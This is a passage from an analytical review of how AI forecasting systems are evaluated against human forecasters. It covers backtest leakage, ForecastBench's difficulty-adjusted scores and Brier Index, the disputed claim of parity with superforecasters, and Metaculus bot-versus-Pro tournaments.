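In Karkar and Chopra's test, news had little effect on average accuracy, which was 64% without it and 62% with it. News helped on finance and sports questions and hurt on entertainment and technology questions. A model can give too much weight to recent headlines, as on the S&P 500 question, or be misled by articles about the wrong subject. For example, one question was whether applications to MATS would open in March, which they did. Without news, the model treated MATS as an academic programme and gave a 58% chance. The search for news returned articles about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which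 has the same initials, and the model lowered its forecast to 35%.

Another question was whether tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June. Karkar and Chopra write that the model switched from a correct "no" to a wrong "yes" after reading speculation about higher tariffs, but in the log in their appendix, the model answers "no" both times. The speculation still made the forecast worse, raising the model's probability of "yes" from 12% to 42%.

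These results differ from Halawi and colleagues' finding that search accounted for most of their system's improvement. The two designs are not directly comparable, because Karkar and Chopra took their snippets from a single search on the question's text, while the earlier system ran many searches and filtered the articles for relevance. A relevance filter should remove results like the trucking-show article.

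### Dates and quantities

Many social and economic questions ask when something will happen or how large a number will be. FOReCAst, the benchmark by Yuan and colleagues, includes 139 questions about dates and 349 about quantities. It tested only small, older models, from GPT-2 to OLMo-2.

All 13 models did badly on dates. The benchmark's error measure runs from 0 for the exact date towards 1 for a distant one, and 12 of the models scored 0.97 or more. The other, a version of OLMo-2 trained to follow instructions, scored 0.87, but on only four questions. No model had more than 26 date questions, so even their ranking is unreliable.

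For questions about quantities, the benchmark uses a curve to compress each error to between 0 and 1, and the result depends on how steep the researchers made the curve. GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, has a relative error of 0.03 on this scale, which does not mean that its answers were off by 3%. It scores 0.75 on the benchmark's measure of absolute error.

FOReCAst's confidence scores do not measure calibration in the usual sense either. For yes/no questions, the benchmark compares the model's confidence with a target based on the Metaculus crowd, instead of with the outcome. If the crowd gave probability $P$ to what actually happened, the target is

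$$C=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(1+\log_2 P)}}$$

This value is 0.50 when the crowd said 50%, but only 0.70 when it said 90% and 0.73 when it was certain. A model that gave the right answer with 90% confidence, the same as the crowd, would lose points for being too confident. The "Brier scores" of 0.32 to 0.82 that Yuan and colleagues report therefore can't be compared with any others in this field.

### What a backtest can establish

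Leakage usually helps the model, so a poor result in a backtest is more convincing than a good one. Halawi and colleagues' system finished behind the crowd even though early-resolving questions may have helped it, so it is hard to argue that it was actually the better forecaster. The claim for FiveThirtyNine holds only if there was no significant leakage, and the test on new questions gave good reason to doubt that.

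Backtests are also useful for comparing two versions of the same system, because the questions and dates stay fixed. Halawi and colleagues used them this way to estimate separately what search and extra training contributed. Leakage can still distort the comparison, because a version with a better search tool may also find more pages that reveal the outcome. Paleka and colleagues similarly point out that rankings can change if some systems exploit a benchmark's flaws more than others.

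The most trustworthy backtest would use questions that opened after the model's release and a news archive saved at the time. It would be close to a live test, except that the researchers would know the outcomes while choosing questions and adjusting the system. None of the backtests described here meets that standard or includes a model released in 2026, so their scores are a poor guide to how well current models forecast.

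## ForecastBench: live questions with a superforecaster baseline

A live test avoids leakage because researchers record every forecast before anyone knows the outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute has run one, ForecastBench, since 2024. In July 2026 the institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the boldest claim so far from a live test. But the superforecasters in that comparison made their forecasts in July 2024. The institute promised a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026 and apparently had not published the results by early December.

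### How a round works

ForecastBench (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) adds new questions to a large bank every night and draws a set from it every two weeks. Each set now contains 500 questions.

The program writes 250 of these, called dataset questions, by filling in templates with figures from public data series. The series include economic statistics, share prices, counts of protests and riots, and facts recorded on Wikipedia. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) gives examples from the September 28, 2025 round. One asks whether the Cleveland Federal Reserve's measure of expected inflation over 30 years will be higher a year later. Another asks whether the Philippines will have more riots in the 30 days before December 27 than in an average 30-day period of the preceding year. Forecasters may have to give up to eight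 probabilities per dataset question, for dates from one week to ten years ahead.

The other 250 are market questions from Polymarket, Manifold, Metaculus and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Forecasters give only one probability for each. Examples are whether a person will set foot on Mars by 2030 and whether US health authorities will report 10,000 cases of H5 bird flu before 2026.

The program fixes the question set ten days before forecasts are due, which leaves time to survey people on the same questions. In the original design, AI teams received the questions only 24 hours before the deadline, too late to answer them all by hand.

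Bare models compete on a baseline leaderboard. A tournament leaderboard also admits forecasting systems and models with extra training, and the parity claim refers to the tournament leaderboard. The institute waits 50 days before ranking a new entry on either leaderboard, so that enough of its questions can resolve. GPT-5, for example, first took part on August 31, 2025 and could not appear until October 20. Rankings still change after that. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an independent analysis of the benchmark's data and code, cites the institute's finding that only about 70% of the top quarter on market questions stays the same after 50 days.

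A preliminary leaderboard shows results sooner, usually after about ten days, but covers only dataset questions. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on it. Three of the four had dropped below the superforecasters by mid-April, according to *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts.

### The 2024 baseline

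Karger and colleagues recruited 39 superforecasters for nine days. Each received 20 questions drawn at random from a set of 200, of which 90 were market questions. About halfway through, they could see one another's forecasts and reasoning, discuss the questions and answer additional ones. On average, eight superforecasters answered each question, and their median forecast became the baseline. The researchers also commissioned a survey of 500 members of the public, with about 49 answers per question.

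| Forecaster | Dataset questions | Market questions | Overall Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecaster median | 0.118 | 0.074 | 0.096 |
| Public median | 0.153 | 0.089 | 0.121 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, shown the platforms' forecasts | 0.138 | 0.107 | 0.122 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, not shown them | 0.138 | 0.133 | 0.136 |

The overall score is the plain average of the other two columns. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model at the time, beat the public on dataset questions but lost to it on market questions. Claude's best score worsened from 0.122 to 0.127 when it was given news articles, even though the benchmark used the search method that Halawi and colleagues had found valuable in their backtest.

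The first question sets also contained pairs of events, and the forecaster had to give a probability for every combination, such as both happening or only the first. Models did badly on these. With the pairs included, the best model, GPT-4o, scored 0.130, and the superforecasters scored 0.076. The superforecasters never saw the pairs, so Karger and colleagues multiplied their probabilities for the separate events, assuming the two events in each pair were independent.

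### Comparing forecasters who share no questions

The superforecasters and the public answered the same 200 questions as the 2024 models, so their raw Brier scores are comparable. Later models have answered different questions, so Bastani and colleagues introduced a difficulty-adjusted Brier score.

For market questions on the tournament leaderboard, the measure of difficulty is the market's own error. If $m$ is the market price on the day the forecasts were due, the adjusted score is

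$$(p-y)^2-(m-y)^2$$

Suppose the market price is 80% and the event happens, so the market's squared error is 0.04. A forecaster who said 90% has an error of 0.01 and gets an adjusted score of −0.03. Lower scores are still better. By August 2026, 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved. On these, Dominus calculates raw Brier scores of 0.0830 for the superforecasters and 0.1003 for the market, so the superforecasters' adjusted score is −0.0173.

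Most dataset questions have no market price. The institute estimates their difficulty with a regression that splits each squared error into a part for the forecaster and a part for the question:

$$(p_{ij}-y_j)^2=a_i+d_j+e_{ij}$$

Here $a_i$ is the usual error of forecaster $i$, $d_j$ is the extra difficulty of question $j$, and $e_{ij}$ is the remaining error. The method depends on models that took part in several rounds. Suppose, for example, that superforecasters score 0.12 on the 2024 questions and an older model scores 0.15. In 2026 the same older model scores 0.18 and a newer one scores 0.15. Because the older model did 0.03 worse in 2026, the regression estimates that the 2026 questions are 0.03 harder. It therefore adjusts the newer model's score from 0.15 to 0.12, level with the superforecasters.

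This works only if the older model was equally good at forecasting both times. But its knowledge goes out of date, so it may do worse in 2026 even if the questions are no harder, and the newer model would then be rated too highly. To limit the problem, the institute stops using a model to estimate difficulty once its training cutoff is more than a year old. Comparing 2024 with 2026 therefore requires a chain of models, and each step adds some error.

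The adjustment for market questions has a similar weakness, because it assumes that market prices were as accurate in 2026 as in 2024. If traders have improved, beating the price by 0.0173 is harder now, so the old human score looks too good next to a new AI score.

Even so, the evidence for the method is fairly encouraging. Dominus reports that in the institute's simulations, the adjusted scores had a rank correlation of 0.91 with forecasters' true skill, against 0.64 for ordinary Brier scores. Dominus also found that the average forecaster does better relative to the market on questions that are hard for the market, so the mix of questions could favor one side. Correcting for this barely changes the superforecasters' adjusted score, which moves from −0.0173 to −0.0179.

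### The Brier Index

In March 2026 the institute began publishing its scores on a scale from 0 to 100, called the Brier Index. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds) defines the index as 100 × (1 − √B), where B is the Brier score. Always answering 50% gives an index of 50, and perfect foresight gives 100. A forecaster who says 70% for every event that happens and 30% for every event that does not gets an index of 70, so the index is not the percentage of questions the forecaster got right.

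An adjusted score can be negative, and a negative number has no real square root. The institute therefore first adds a constant $C$, which for market questions is the average difficulty of all those that have resolved:

$$\text{Brier Index}=100\times\left(1-\sqrt{\text{adjusted score}+C}\right)$$

In August 2026, $C$ was 0.0769, so the superforecasters' rescaled score was −0.0173 + 0.0769 = 0.0596. The square root of that score is 0.244, which gives an index of 75.6. In April, the same forecasts had given them an index of 80.3.

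| Superforecasters on market questions | April 9, 2026 | August 10, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted score | −0.0173 | −0.0173 |
| Average difficulty, $C$ | 0.0561 | 0.0769 |
| Rescaled score | 0.0388 | 0.0596 |
| Brier Index | 80.3 | 75.6 |

Dominus shows that the superforecasters lost 4.7 points only because the market questions that resolved between April and August raised the average difficulty by 37%.

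The moving scale also hides progress by AI systems. The best AI entry on market questions had an index of 75.8 in April, and a system from the forecasting company Cassi AI had 76.6 in August. On April's scale, Cassi's adjusted score of −0.0220 would have given it an index of 81.5, above the superforecasters' 80.3.

Percentages calculated from rescaled scores have the same problem. In April Good Judgment wrote that the best AI's error on market questions was about 50% larger than the superforecasters', 0.059 against 0.039. With the August value of $C$, the same forecasts would have put the AI's error only about a third above the superforecasters'. The difference between two adjusted scores is a safer measure because it does not depend on $C$. On market questions, the superforecasters led the best AI by about 0.020 in April and trailed Cassi by about 0.005 in August.

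Kučinskas and colleagues at first described the index as strictly proper. The Forecasting Research Institute withdrew that claim after a reader pointed out that, for a single question, the index depends on the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, which rewards exaggerated forecasts. The mistake does not affect the rankings, because the institute averages the scores before taking the square root.

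### From a clear gap to a near tie

In October 2025, the superforecasters had an overall difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081. The best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101, though it ranked first among models partly because it repeated the market prices included in its prompt. The public's median forecast had fallen from second place a year earlier to 22nd.

The institute opened the tournament leaderboard to outside teams that month. In January 2026, Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds reported in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that two outside entries, a preview of xAI's Grok 4.20 and an earlier system from Cassi, were tied for second place. They trailed the superforecasters by 0.017, about as much as the best models had improved over the previous year.

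The institute also fitted straight lines to the best models' scores to estimate when AI would catch up with superforecasters. Its estimate was November 2026 in both October and January. By March it was March 2027, and the switch to the Brier Index moved it to May 2027, because the two scales are not linearly related. The margins of error were a year or more in each direction. In a survey the institute published in February 2026, superforecasters expected a longer wait, and their median answer was that AI would beat the benchmark by 2028.

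The gap closed sooner than that. AI systems matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May 2026, and Cassi's new system passed them on market questions on June 29. In its July post, the institute called several systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the overall score. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi, 0.15 and 0.16 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. On the preliminary leaderboard, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters.

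An earlier claim of parity was based on a backtest. *AI forecasting in 2026* lists a system with a Brier score of 0.108 on two ForecastBench rounds, compared with 0.111 for the superforecasters, but both rounds had already resolved when the system answered them.

### Why a p-value of 0.41 does not prove equality

The p-value means that if Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one, in the same direction, 41% of the time. The data therefore give no reason to reject equality, but they may not rule out a sizeable difference either. A test with very few questions would nearly always produce a high p-value, however unequal the forecasters were.

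The xAI and Google DeepMind systems had one-sided p-values of about 0.15, which means that each trailed the superforecasters by roughly one standard error, the typical size of a chance fluctuation. Such a result is as consistent with a true gap twice the observed size as it is with no gap.

In Dominus's figures for market questions, the superforecasters have an adjusted score of −0.0173 (95% confidence interval −0.0354 to −0.0016) and Cassi's system has −0.0220 (−0.0403 to −0.0055). Given both intervals, Cassi's system could be anywhere from about 0.03 better than the superforecasters to about 0.02 worse. A gap of 0.02 would be as large as the superforecasters' lead in April.

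To show that two forecasters are about equally good, a researcher has to decide in advance the largest gap that would not matter, say 0.01, and then collect enough data to rule out a larger one. By the figures above, that would take superforecaster predictions on at least 160 resolved market questions, even if Cassi's accuracy were known exactly and the two were equally accurate. The 2024 round had only 90 market questions, so its forecasts cannot show this even after every question resolves.

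Luck could also have helped the leader, because so many systems take part. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a respondent to the institute's February survey warning that "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance." Luck is a less convincing explanation when several teams come close at once, but their results are not independent, since they answered many of the same questions and may have built on the same models.

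The institute itself states most of these limits. It writes that the overlapping margins of error are more consistent with parity than with AI superiority, that the results may shift as more questions resolve, and that the comparison with 2024 becomes less reliable over time. Later accounts have not always kept the qualification. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a human forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, keeps the wording "statistically indistinguishable". But by November, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* was citing ForecastBench as an example of AI forecasters that "equal or beat" top human performance.

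### The dispute over the human baseline

Good Judgment replied to the parity claim within about a week, in *Not So Fast*. The company depends on income from human forecasts, so it has a direct interest in the answer, but readers can check its objections against the benchmark's design.

It objects first that AI systems keep improving while the human baseline has not changed since July 2024. A fixed baseline is useful for measuring AI progress, provided that the difficulty adjustment works, but it is less suited to claims about superforecasters today, who can use language models in their own research. Bastani and colleagues had already suggested that this might raise human accuracy.

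Good Judgment also says that the superforecasters worked "largely alone, with minimal updating", although research on its own method found that teams outperform individuals. "Largely alone" is an overstatement, because participants spent roughly the second half of the experiment in a group stage where they could discuss every question. Still, the effort was smaller than what the company sells. A basic order includes at least 16 superforecasters per question, twice the benchmark's average, and they revise their forecasts as news arrives. The lack of updating doesn't favor AI systems within ForecastBench, because they can't revise their answers after the deadline either, but it means the benchmark leaves out part of what professional forecasters do.

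A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's October post on the Effective Altruism Forum complained of the opposite bias. The benchmark often compares one model with the median of several superforecasters, which gives the humans the advantage of a crowd. This was a fair point about GPT-4.5, but it applies less to Cassi's system, which combines several models.

The objection to the questions is harder to dismiss. The institute values market questions because they often call for judgment about new, one-off events. Good Judgment points out that the July post's examples include whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Sports databases and climate records will settle both questions, and their past data give a good starting estimate, which a machine can process faster than a person.

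Some market questions are also nearly over when forecasters see them. One question in the September 28, 2025 round was whether fighting between India and Pakistan would kill or injure at least 100 uniformed personnel between June 2 and September 30. Only two days remained, so a forecaster who knew the count so far could be almost certain of the answer. Dominus finds that half of all market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100%. Answering such questions well depends more on up-to-date information than on foresight.

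Cassi's entry has the date May 10, 2026 in its name, so by the time of the July post, only its one-week and one-month dataset forecasts could have resolved, along with market questions that ended early. The superforecasters' record includes dataset forecasts for up to a year ahead. The adjustment accounts for question difficulty, but it can't show whether a system that does well over a month would do equally well over a year.

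Good Judgment also asks whether the leading systems are merely repeating market prices, and cites the large lead of professional forecasters in Metaculus's tournaments. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that this lead has since shrunk to 0.26 points per question (p = 0.935).

The company expects the promised new round to repeat the old faults, and would prefer a continuing contest with regular updates and questions chosen by real decision-makers. Even a round in the old format would be a large improvement in one respect if people and current systems answered the same questions on the same day. An unusually hard or easy set of questions then affects both groups' scores, so much of the noise cancels out when they are compared. When people and systems shared questions in 2024, the superforecasters' score had a margin of error of ±0.02, yet Karger and colleagues could still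 distinguish it from the public's score, which was only 0.025 worse (p < 0.001).

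## Metaculus tournaments: bots against professional forecasters

The claim of parity on ForecastBench is based on comparing current AI systems' forecasts with those people made in July 2024. Metaculus avoids this timing mismatch in its tournaments by giving bots and Pro forecasters the same questions at about the same time.

In *Large Language Model Prediction Capabilities*, Schoenegger and Park (2023) entered GPT-4 in a three-month Metaculus tournament held in 2023 with 843 human participants. GPT-4 was significantly less accurate than the crowd median, and its accuracy did not differ significantly from always forecasting 50%.

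A follow-up, *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024), merged the forecasts of twelve models on 31 questions from a tournament that began in late 2023. The merged forecast beat a forecast of 50% on every question. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between it and the median forecast of 925 people, but with only 31 questions they could have missed a sizeable gap. The models also leaned towards "yes". Their average forecast was above 50%, although about half of the questions resolved each way, and merging does not remove an error that most of the models share.

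### The design

Metaculus began its bot tournaments in the third quarter of 2024 under the name AI Benchmarking and now calls them FutureEval. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the spring 2026 season, which had 173 bots. Outside developers built 111 of them, and Metaculus ran the rest. A new question opened every two hours, day and night, and closed after 90 minutes, which made it hard for developers to answer by hand.

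Metaculus scored 297 questions and annulled 30 others. Slightly more than half of the scored questions were yes/no, such as whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing before March 15. Others were numeric, such as Tesla's first-quarter deliveries, or multiple-choice. For a numeric question, a forecaster submits a whole probability distribution.

Ten Pros answered a random third of the questions, 99 of which counted. They had three days for each question, and the bots answered during the last 90 minutes of that period. A Pro who forecast early and didn't update would therefore have had slightly older news than the bots. The Pros could see and discuss one another's forecasts, but Metaculus hid those forecasts from the bots so that no bot could copy them. *AI forecasting in 2026* points out that Pros use language models too, so the human team may have had machine help.

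Metaculus then merged the ten Pros into one team and ten bots into another. A team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts for yes/no questions and the average of their distributions for numeric questions. Metaculus chose the ten bots with the highest total scores on questions that the Pros did not answer, because choosing them by their results on the questions that both groups answered would have favored bots that happened to be lucky on those questions.

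### Peer scores and head-to-head scores

A peer score measures how much better a forecaster did than the other participants on the same question. Let $p_i$ be the probability that forecaster $i$ gave to what actually happened, and let $n$ be the number of forecasters. At any one moment, the peer score is

$$\frac{100}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\ln\frac{p_i}{p_j}$$

The ordinary peer score covers the whole time a question is open. The bot tournaments use the spot peer score, which counts only the forecasts in place when the question closes.

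One spring question was whether Anthropic would be a designated supply chain risk on May 1, 2026, and it resolved yes. Suppose three forecasters had given this probabilities of 60%, 75% and 90%. The forecaster at 75% scores 100 × (ln(0.75/0.60) + ln(0.75/0.90)) / 2 = 2.0. The forecasters at 60% and 90% score −31.4 and 29.4, so the three scores add to zero.

The head-to-head score applies the same formula to two participants. If the bot team says 60% and the Pro team says 75%, the bot team's score after a "yes" is

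$$100\ln\frac{0.60}{0.75}=-22.3$$

If the question resolved "no", the score would be 100 × ln(0.40/0.25) = 47.0. The bots cannot influence the Pros' forecast, so the score is proper, like the logarithmic score.

On yes/no questions, an average of −20 means the bot team typically gave the actual outcome about 82% of the probability that the Pros gave it, for example 61% when the Pros gave 75%. An average of −1.25 corresponds to the bot team giving 74% when the Pros gave 75%.

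### Six seasons of results

| Season | Bot team's average head-to-head score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 (implied by the p-value) |

The Pros won clearly in three of the first four seasons, and the bots showed no steady improvement over that period. The gap then shrank by almost 19 points between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026. The two intervals imply a standard error of about 4.7 for that change, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, although the two seasons used different questions. The fall 2025 bot tournament had no comparison with Pros, so it is unclear whether the gap narrowed suddenly or gradually.

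The intervals also show that the two teams' scores on individual questions were closer together in spring 2026 than in the second quarter of 2025. The standard deviation of the head-to-head score across questions fell from about 42 points to about 18. Either the teams had fewer large disagreements or the later questions left less room for them.

The summer score, which Metaculus published on December 1, 2026, is closer to zero than the spring score but less precise. Wilson reports a p-value of 0.935 for the summer score, which implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, compared with 1.8 in spring. The change between the two seasons is far too small to be evidence of progress (p = 0.784).

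### How many questions it would take

The spring interval is wide compared with the gap it surrounds. It extends 3.62 points on either side of −1.25. With 99 questions, that margin is about 1.98 standard errors, so the standard deviation $s$ per question is

$$s\approx\frac{3.62}{1.98}\sqrt{99}\approx18$$

Suppose the Pros really are 1.25 points better, and Metaculus wants an 80% chance of detecting this with a two-sided test at the 5% level. The number of questions it needs is

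$$n\approx\left(\frac{(1.96+0.84)\,s}{1.25}\right)^2\approx1{,}650$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detecting the gap. At 99 questions per season, this would take nearly 17 seasons, during which developers would replace the bots many times. It would take even longer if the outcomes of many questions depended on the same events. The spring tournament had about a 10% chance of detecting a gap that small. A true gap of about 5 points would have given it an 80% chance.

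The spring result is good evidence that the bots came close to the Pros, though it doesn't reliably show who is ahead. The interval excludes a Pro lead of more than 4.9 points, which is only a quarter of the lead the Pros had a year earlier.

The Pros also did better on 64% of the spring questions, which would be unlikely if each team had an even chance of winning each question. The averages were nearly equal because many of the bots' wins were larger. This may be because the Pros gave more extreme probabilities. For example, suppose the Pros give an event 3% and the bots give it 6%. The bots lose 3.1 points if it doesn't happen and gain 69.3 if it does. They would lose on most questions of this kind but gain points overall if such events happened more than about 4.3% of the time.

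### Individual rankings and question types

Individual Pros did better against individual bots than the team result suggests. In spring, when Metaculus ranked everyone together on the 99 shared questions, Pros took the first nine places. GreeneiBot2, which won the bot tournament, came tenth, and another bot came eleventh, just ahead of the last Pro. In summer, Pros took the top four places but only six of the top ten.

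In spring the best single bot scored −4.51 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Merging forecasts may help bots more than Pros, because each Pro has already seen the other Pros' forecasts and arguments, so an individual Pro's forecast is already partly a group forecast. The individual rankings are also noisier than the team comparison, since many of the confidence intervals overlap.

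The bot team's spring scores were −2.51 on yes/no questions, −5.02 on multiple-choice questions and 3.47 on numeric questions. A year earlier, they were −14.8, −32.9 and −23.2. Metaculus advises against giving these differences much weight because only nine of the shared questions were multiple-choice and 27 were numeric.

The bots' lead on numeric questions may not reflect better judgment, either. Metaculus's software rejects numeric forecasts that put almost no probability inside the expected range, which protects bots from their worst mistakes, although the website stops people from submitting such forecasts too. When an answer had to be a whole number, such as how many aircraft Airbus would deliver in a month, some developers had their bots put all the probability on whole numbers and none on the decimals in between. This raised the bots' scores without requiring better knowledge of the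 outcome. People have to draw their distributions by hand on a screen and can't easily do the same. When Metaculus notices the problem, it converts such questions to a format that removes the advantage.

### Why merging every bot makes the forecast worse

In summer 2026, a team of the ten best bots scored −0.26 against the Pros, while a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. The spring results were similar. Teams of two to ten bots did about equally well, larger teams did worse, and the decline levelled off at around 50 bots.

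Combining forecasts helps when forecasters make different mistakes, and helps less when their errors are correlated. For illustration, if the bots are equally accurate and every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.6, averaging ten bots reduces the error variance to 64% of a single bot's, and averaging all 274 reduces it to 60.1%. The additional 264 bots therefore add almost no benefit, and in practice they are less accurate than the first ten. If most of the bots have missed an important news report, the median forecast won't reflect it either.

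Many bots probably share mistakes because they use the same few language models and news services. Some developers take this into account when choosing models. For example, nostreambot, which came 11th in spring and whose code is public, includes xAI's Grok because Grok's forecasts are less correlated with those of the other models.

### How a leading system makes a forecast

According to its developer's published outline, GreeneiBot2 downloads the open questions and starts several kinds of research at once. It collects news from the search service AskNews, gets longer research reports from other search tools, and takes screenshots of the web pages that will settle the question so that a language model can read them. Language models then use this material to make forecasts. For a numeric question, the program turns their estimates into a full distribution, with spikes where single values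 are especially likely. It checks that the result meets Metaculus's rules and merges several runs into one forecast.

Other leading systems differ mainly in where they get information and how they combine models. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, the British startup Mantic gives its system paywalled data. Preseen, another forecasting company, is trying to score news pundits on their past accuracy to decide which ones its system should use. Some systems have models from different companies investigate separate parts of a question and then debate the answer.

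The final number may not match any one model's forecast. If three runs give 40%, 70% and 90%, the system submits the median, 70%, although the other two runs differ from it by 30 and 20 points. A good tournament score is evidence about the whole procedure and does not show that any of the underlying models has a stable credence of 70%.

Metaculus's own bots are much simpler. They are close to bare models with a summary of recent news. All of them get essentially the same prompt of about 30 lines, with instructions to note how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and how the question could resolve either way. The prompt also includes a reminder that the world usually changes slowly. The program runs the prompt five times and merges the answers.

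These simple fixed-prompt bots have fallen in the rankings. One using OpenAI's o1 won the tournament in the first quarter of 2025, and one using its successor, o3, came second of 96 in the next quarter. The best fixed-prompt bot came 14th of 134 in fall 2025 and 18th of 173 in spring 2026.

In fall 2025 the five best systems built on GPT-5 beat a simple GPT-5 bot by 5 to 11 peer-score points per question. *AI forecasting in 2026* equates this with about nine months of progress in the underlying models, which had been gaining about 0.9 points a month. That estimate is probably too high, since the five were the best performers and some of their lead may have been luck. The spring comparison is also flawed because developers could switch to newer models during the season while Metaculus's bots kept theirs. The best fixed-prompt bot used GPT-5.1, but nine of the ten highest-scoring developers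 who answered a survey used GPT-5.4.

Metaculus ran eight models with the same prompt at two reasoning settings each, and all eight scored better at the higher setting. GPT-5.1 averaged 11.3 points with high reasoning and 4.6 without. If the setting made no difference, this result would have a probability of only 0.4%, though that figure assumes the comparisons are more independent than they are, since the models answered the same questions. This is a fairer test of reasoning than Nel's comparison of different companies' models on Kalshi questions, but it measures overall accuracy, so it does not show whether calibration also improved.

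The evidence on search is less clear. Eleven bots used the same model, DeepSeek-R1, with different search arrangements, including one with no research at all. The bot that used AskNews had a better average score than the one without research, but their confidence intervals overlapped. *What AI Forecasting Strategy Works Best*, Metaculus' survey of developers about their own methods, is also inconclusive. Metaculus tested 33 associations between a bot's features and its score. Four had p-values below 0.05, but none remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

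Reliability also affects a bot's score. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that nostreambot lost 80 points on a single question because of an error in units, and about 150 more by missing ten questions. Some systems limit how close a forecast can get to 0 or 100%, so that one misread question can't cancel the gains from many good forecasts.

### The Metaculus Cup

People and bots also compete in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest that anyone can enter. In the summer 2026 Cup, which ended in early September, bots finished first, second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. No bot had won before. Preseen's bot had come third in the spring.

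The winning bots have a clear advantage in how much they can read. Telling the Future, whose author works with Preseen, describes how Preseen's bot read Amharic election results in documents from Ethiopia's election board for one Cup question and monitored Vatican newsletters for another. Few amateurs would do this much research for every question.

A Cup ranking is nevertheless weaker evidence than the comparison of teams. The winner is the most successful of hundreds of entrants, so luck plays a larger role than it does for a team chosen in advance. The spring Cup also had only about fifty questions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. GreeneiBot2's scores in the spring bot tournament had a standard deviation of about 32 points per question. Over fifty questions, that would give its average a margin of error of about 9 points in each direction. The top ten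 bots in that tournament were less than 6 points apart, so a contest of fifty questions could easily have ranked them differently.

A bot's rank can also look better than it is when many entrants answer only a few questions. One of Metaculus's fixed-prompt bots came 33rd of 1,130 in the spring 2026 Cup, in the top 3%, but it also ranked 33rd among the 54 people who answered more than three-quarters of the questions. The Cup has no fixed panel of Pros who answer every question, so a bot's rank depends partly on which strong forecasters take part that season.

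### Forecasts over many years

Good Judgment objects that Metaculus's tournament questions are all short-term, which limits what they can show about forecasting in general. The spring tournament's dates support this objection, since all its questions resolved between January and May 2026.

Over a few weeks, a forecaster can often do well by finding the latest figure and assuming that little will change. The latest news is less useful over several years, because new policies, inventions and crises have more time to matter. But Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters could separate events from non-events 300 days ahead as well as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead. No bot has yet had a comparable test in these tournaments.

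Bots can also answer long-range questions, though nobody can score those forecasts for years. Astral Codex Ten asked a system built by FutureSearch whether the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. The system used three subsidiary programs to do research and, after five minutes, gave a probability of 7% with a sensible list of obstacles, such as the more than 200 viruses that cause colds.

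Astral Codex Ten's *Suggest Questions For The 2027 ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest* invites AI systems to compete on roughly 35 questions that resolve by the end of 2027. Metaculus will publish its own AI forecasts on every question, so human entrants can consult them.

The speed of AI progress is harder to forecast, because one wrong assumption can make many forecasts wrong at once. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and AI experts how likely an AI was to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters said about 2% and the experts about 9%. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced results at that standard in July 2025. One surprise does not prove poor calibration, but superforecasters also expected AI to take until 2028 to beat them on ForecastBench, and AI systems roughly matched them in 2026.

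In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) estimated that AI would pass the Pros by mid-2027. It extended the trend for single models with a fixed prompt, the best of which was then about 16 peer-score points behind the Pros. The bot team nearly tied the Pro team in 2026, but it merges ten much more elaborate systems, so the mid-2027 estimate may still turn out to be about right.

Tournaments that last a few months can't show whether bots also underestimate AI progress over several years. Language models learn from human writing, so they may have picked up the same assumptions about how fast AI will advance. If most of the bots in a team share those assumptions, merging their forecasts will preserve the error, just as merging the forecasts of twelve models in 2023 preserved their lean towards "yes".

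## Comparing models with market prices

Metaculus has to recruit Pro forecasters to compare its bots with humans. In a prediction market, the price provides a human forecast for every question at any time. A model with no forecasting skill can score well by repeating that price, so it is more informative to measure how much a forecaster improves on it, as Paleka and colleagues proposed.

### Why the price is hard to beat

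Suppose a contract pays one dollar if an event happens and trades at 60 cents. A trader with good reason to think the event has a 70% chance can expect to make 10 cents on average by buying it, and the purchase pushes the price up. Anyone with better information has the same incentive to trade, so the price comes to combine what many people know. *Prediction Arena* (2026), a benchmark in which models trade with real money, cites earlier research in which markets were more accurate than polls and expert panels over long periods.

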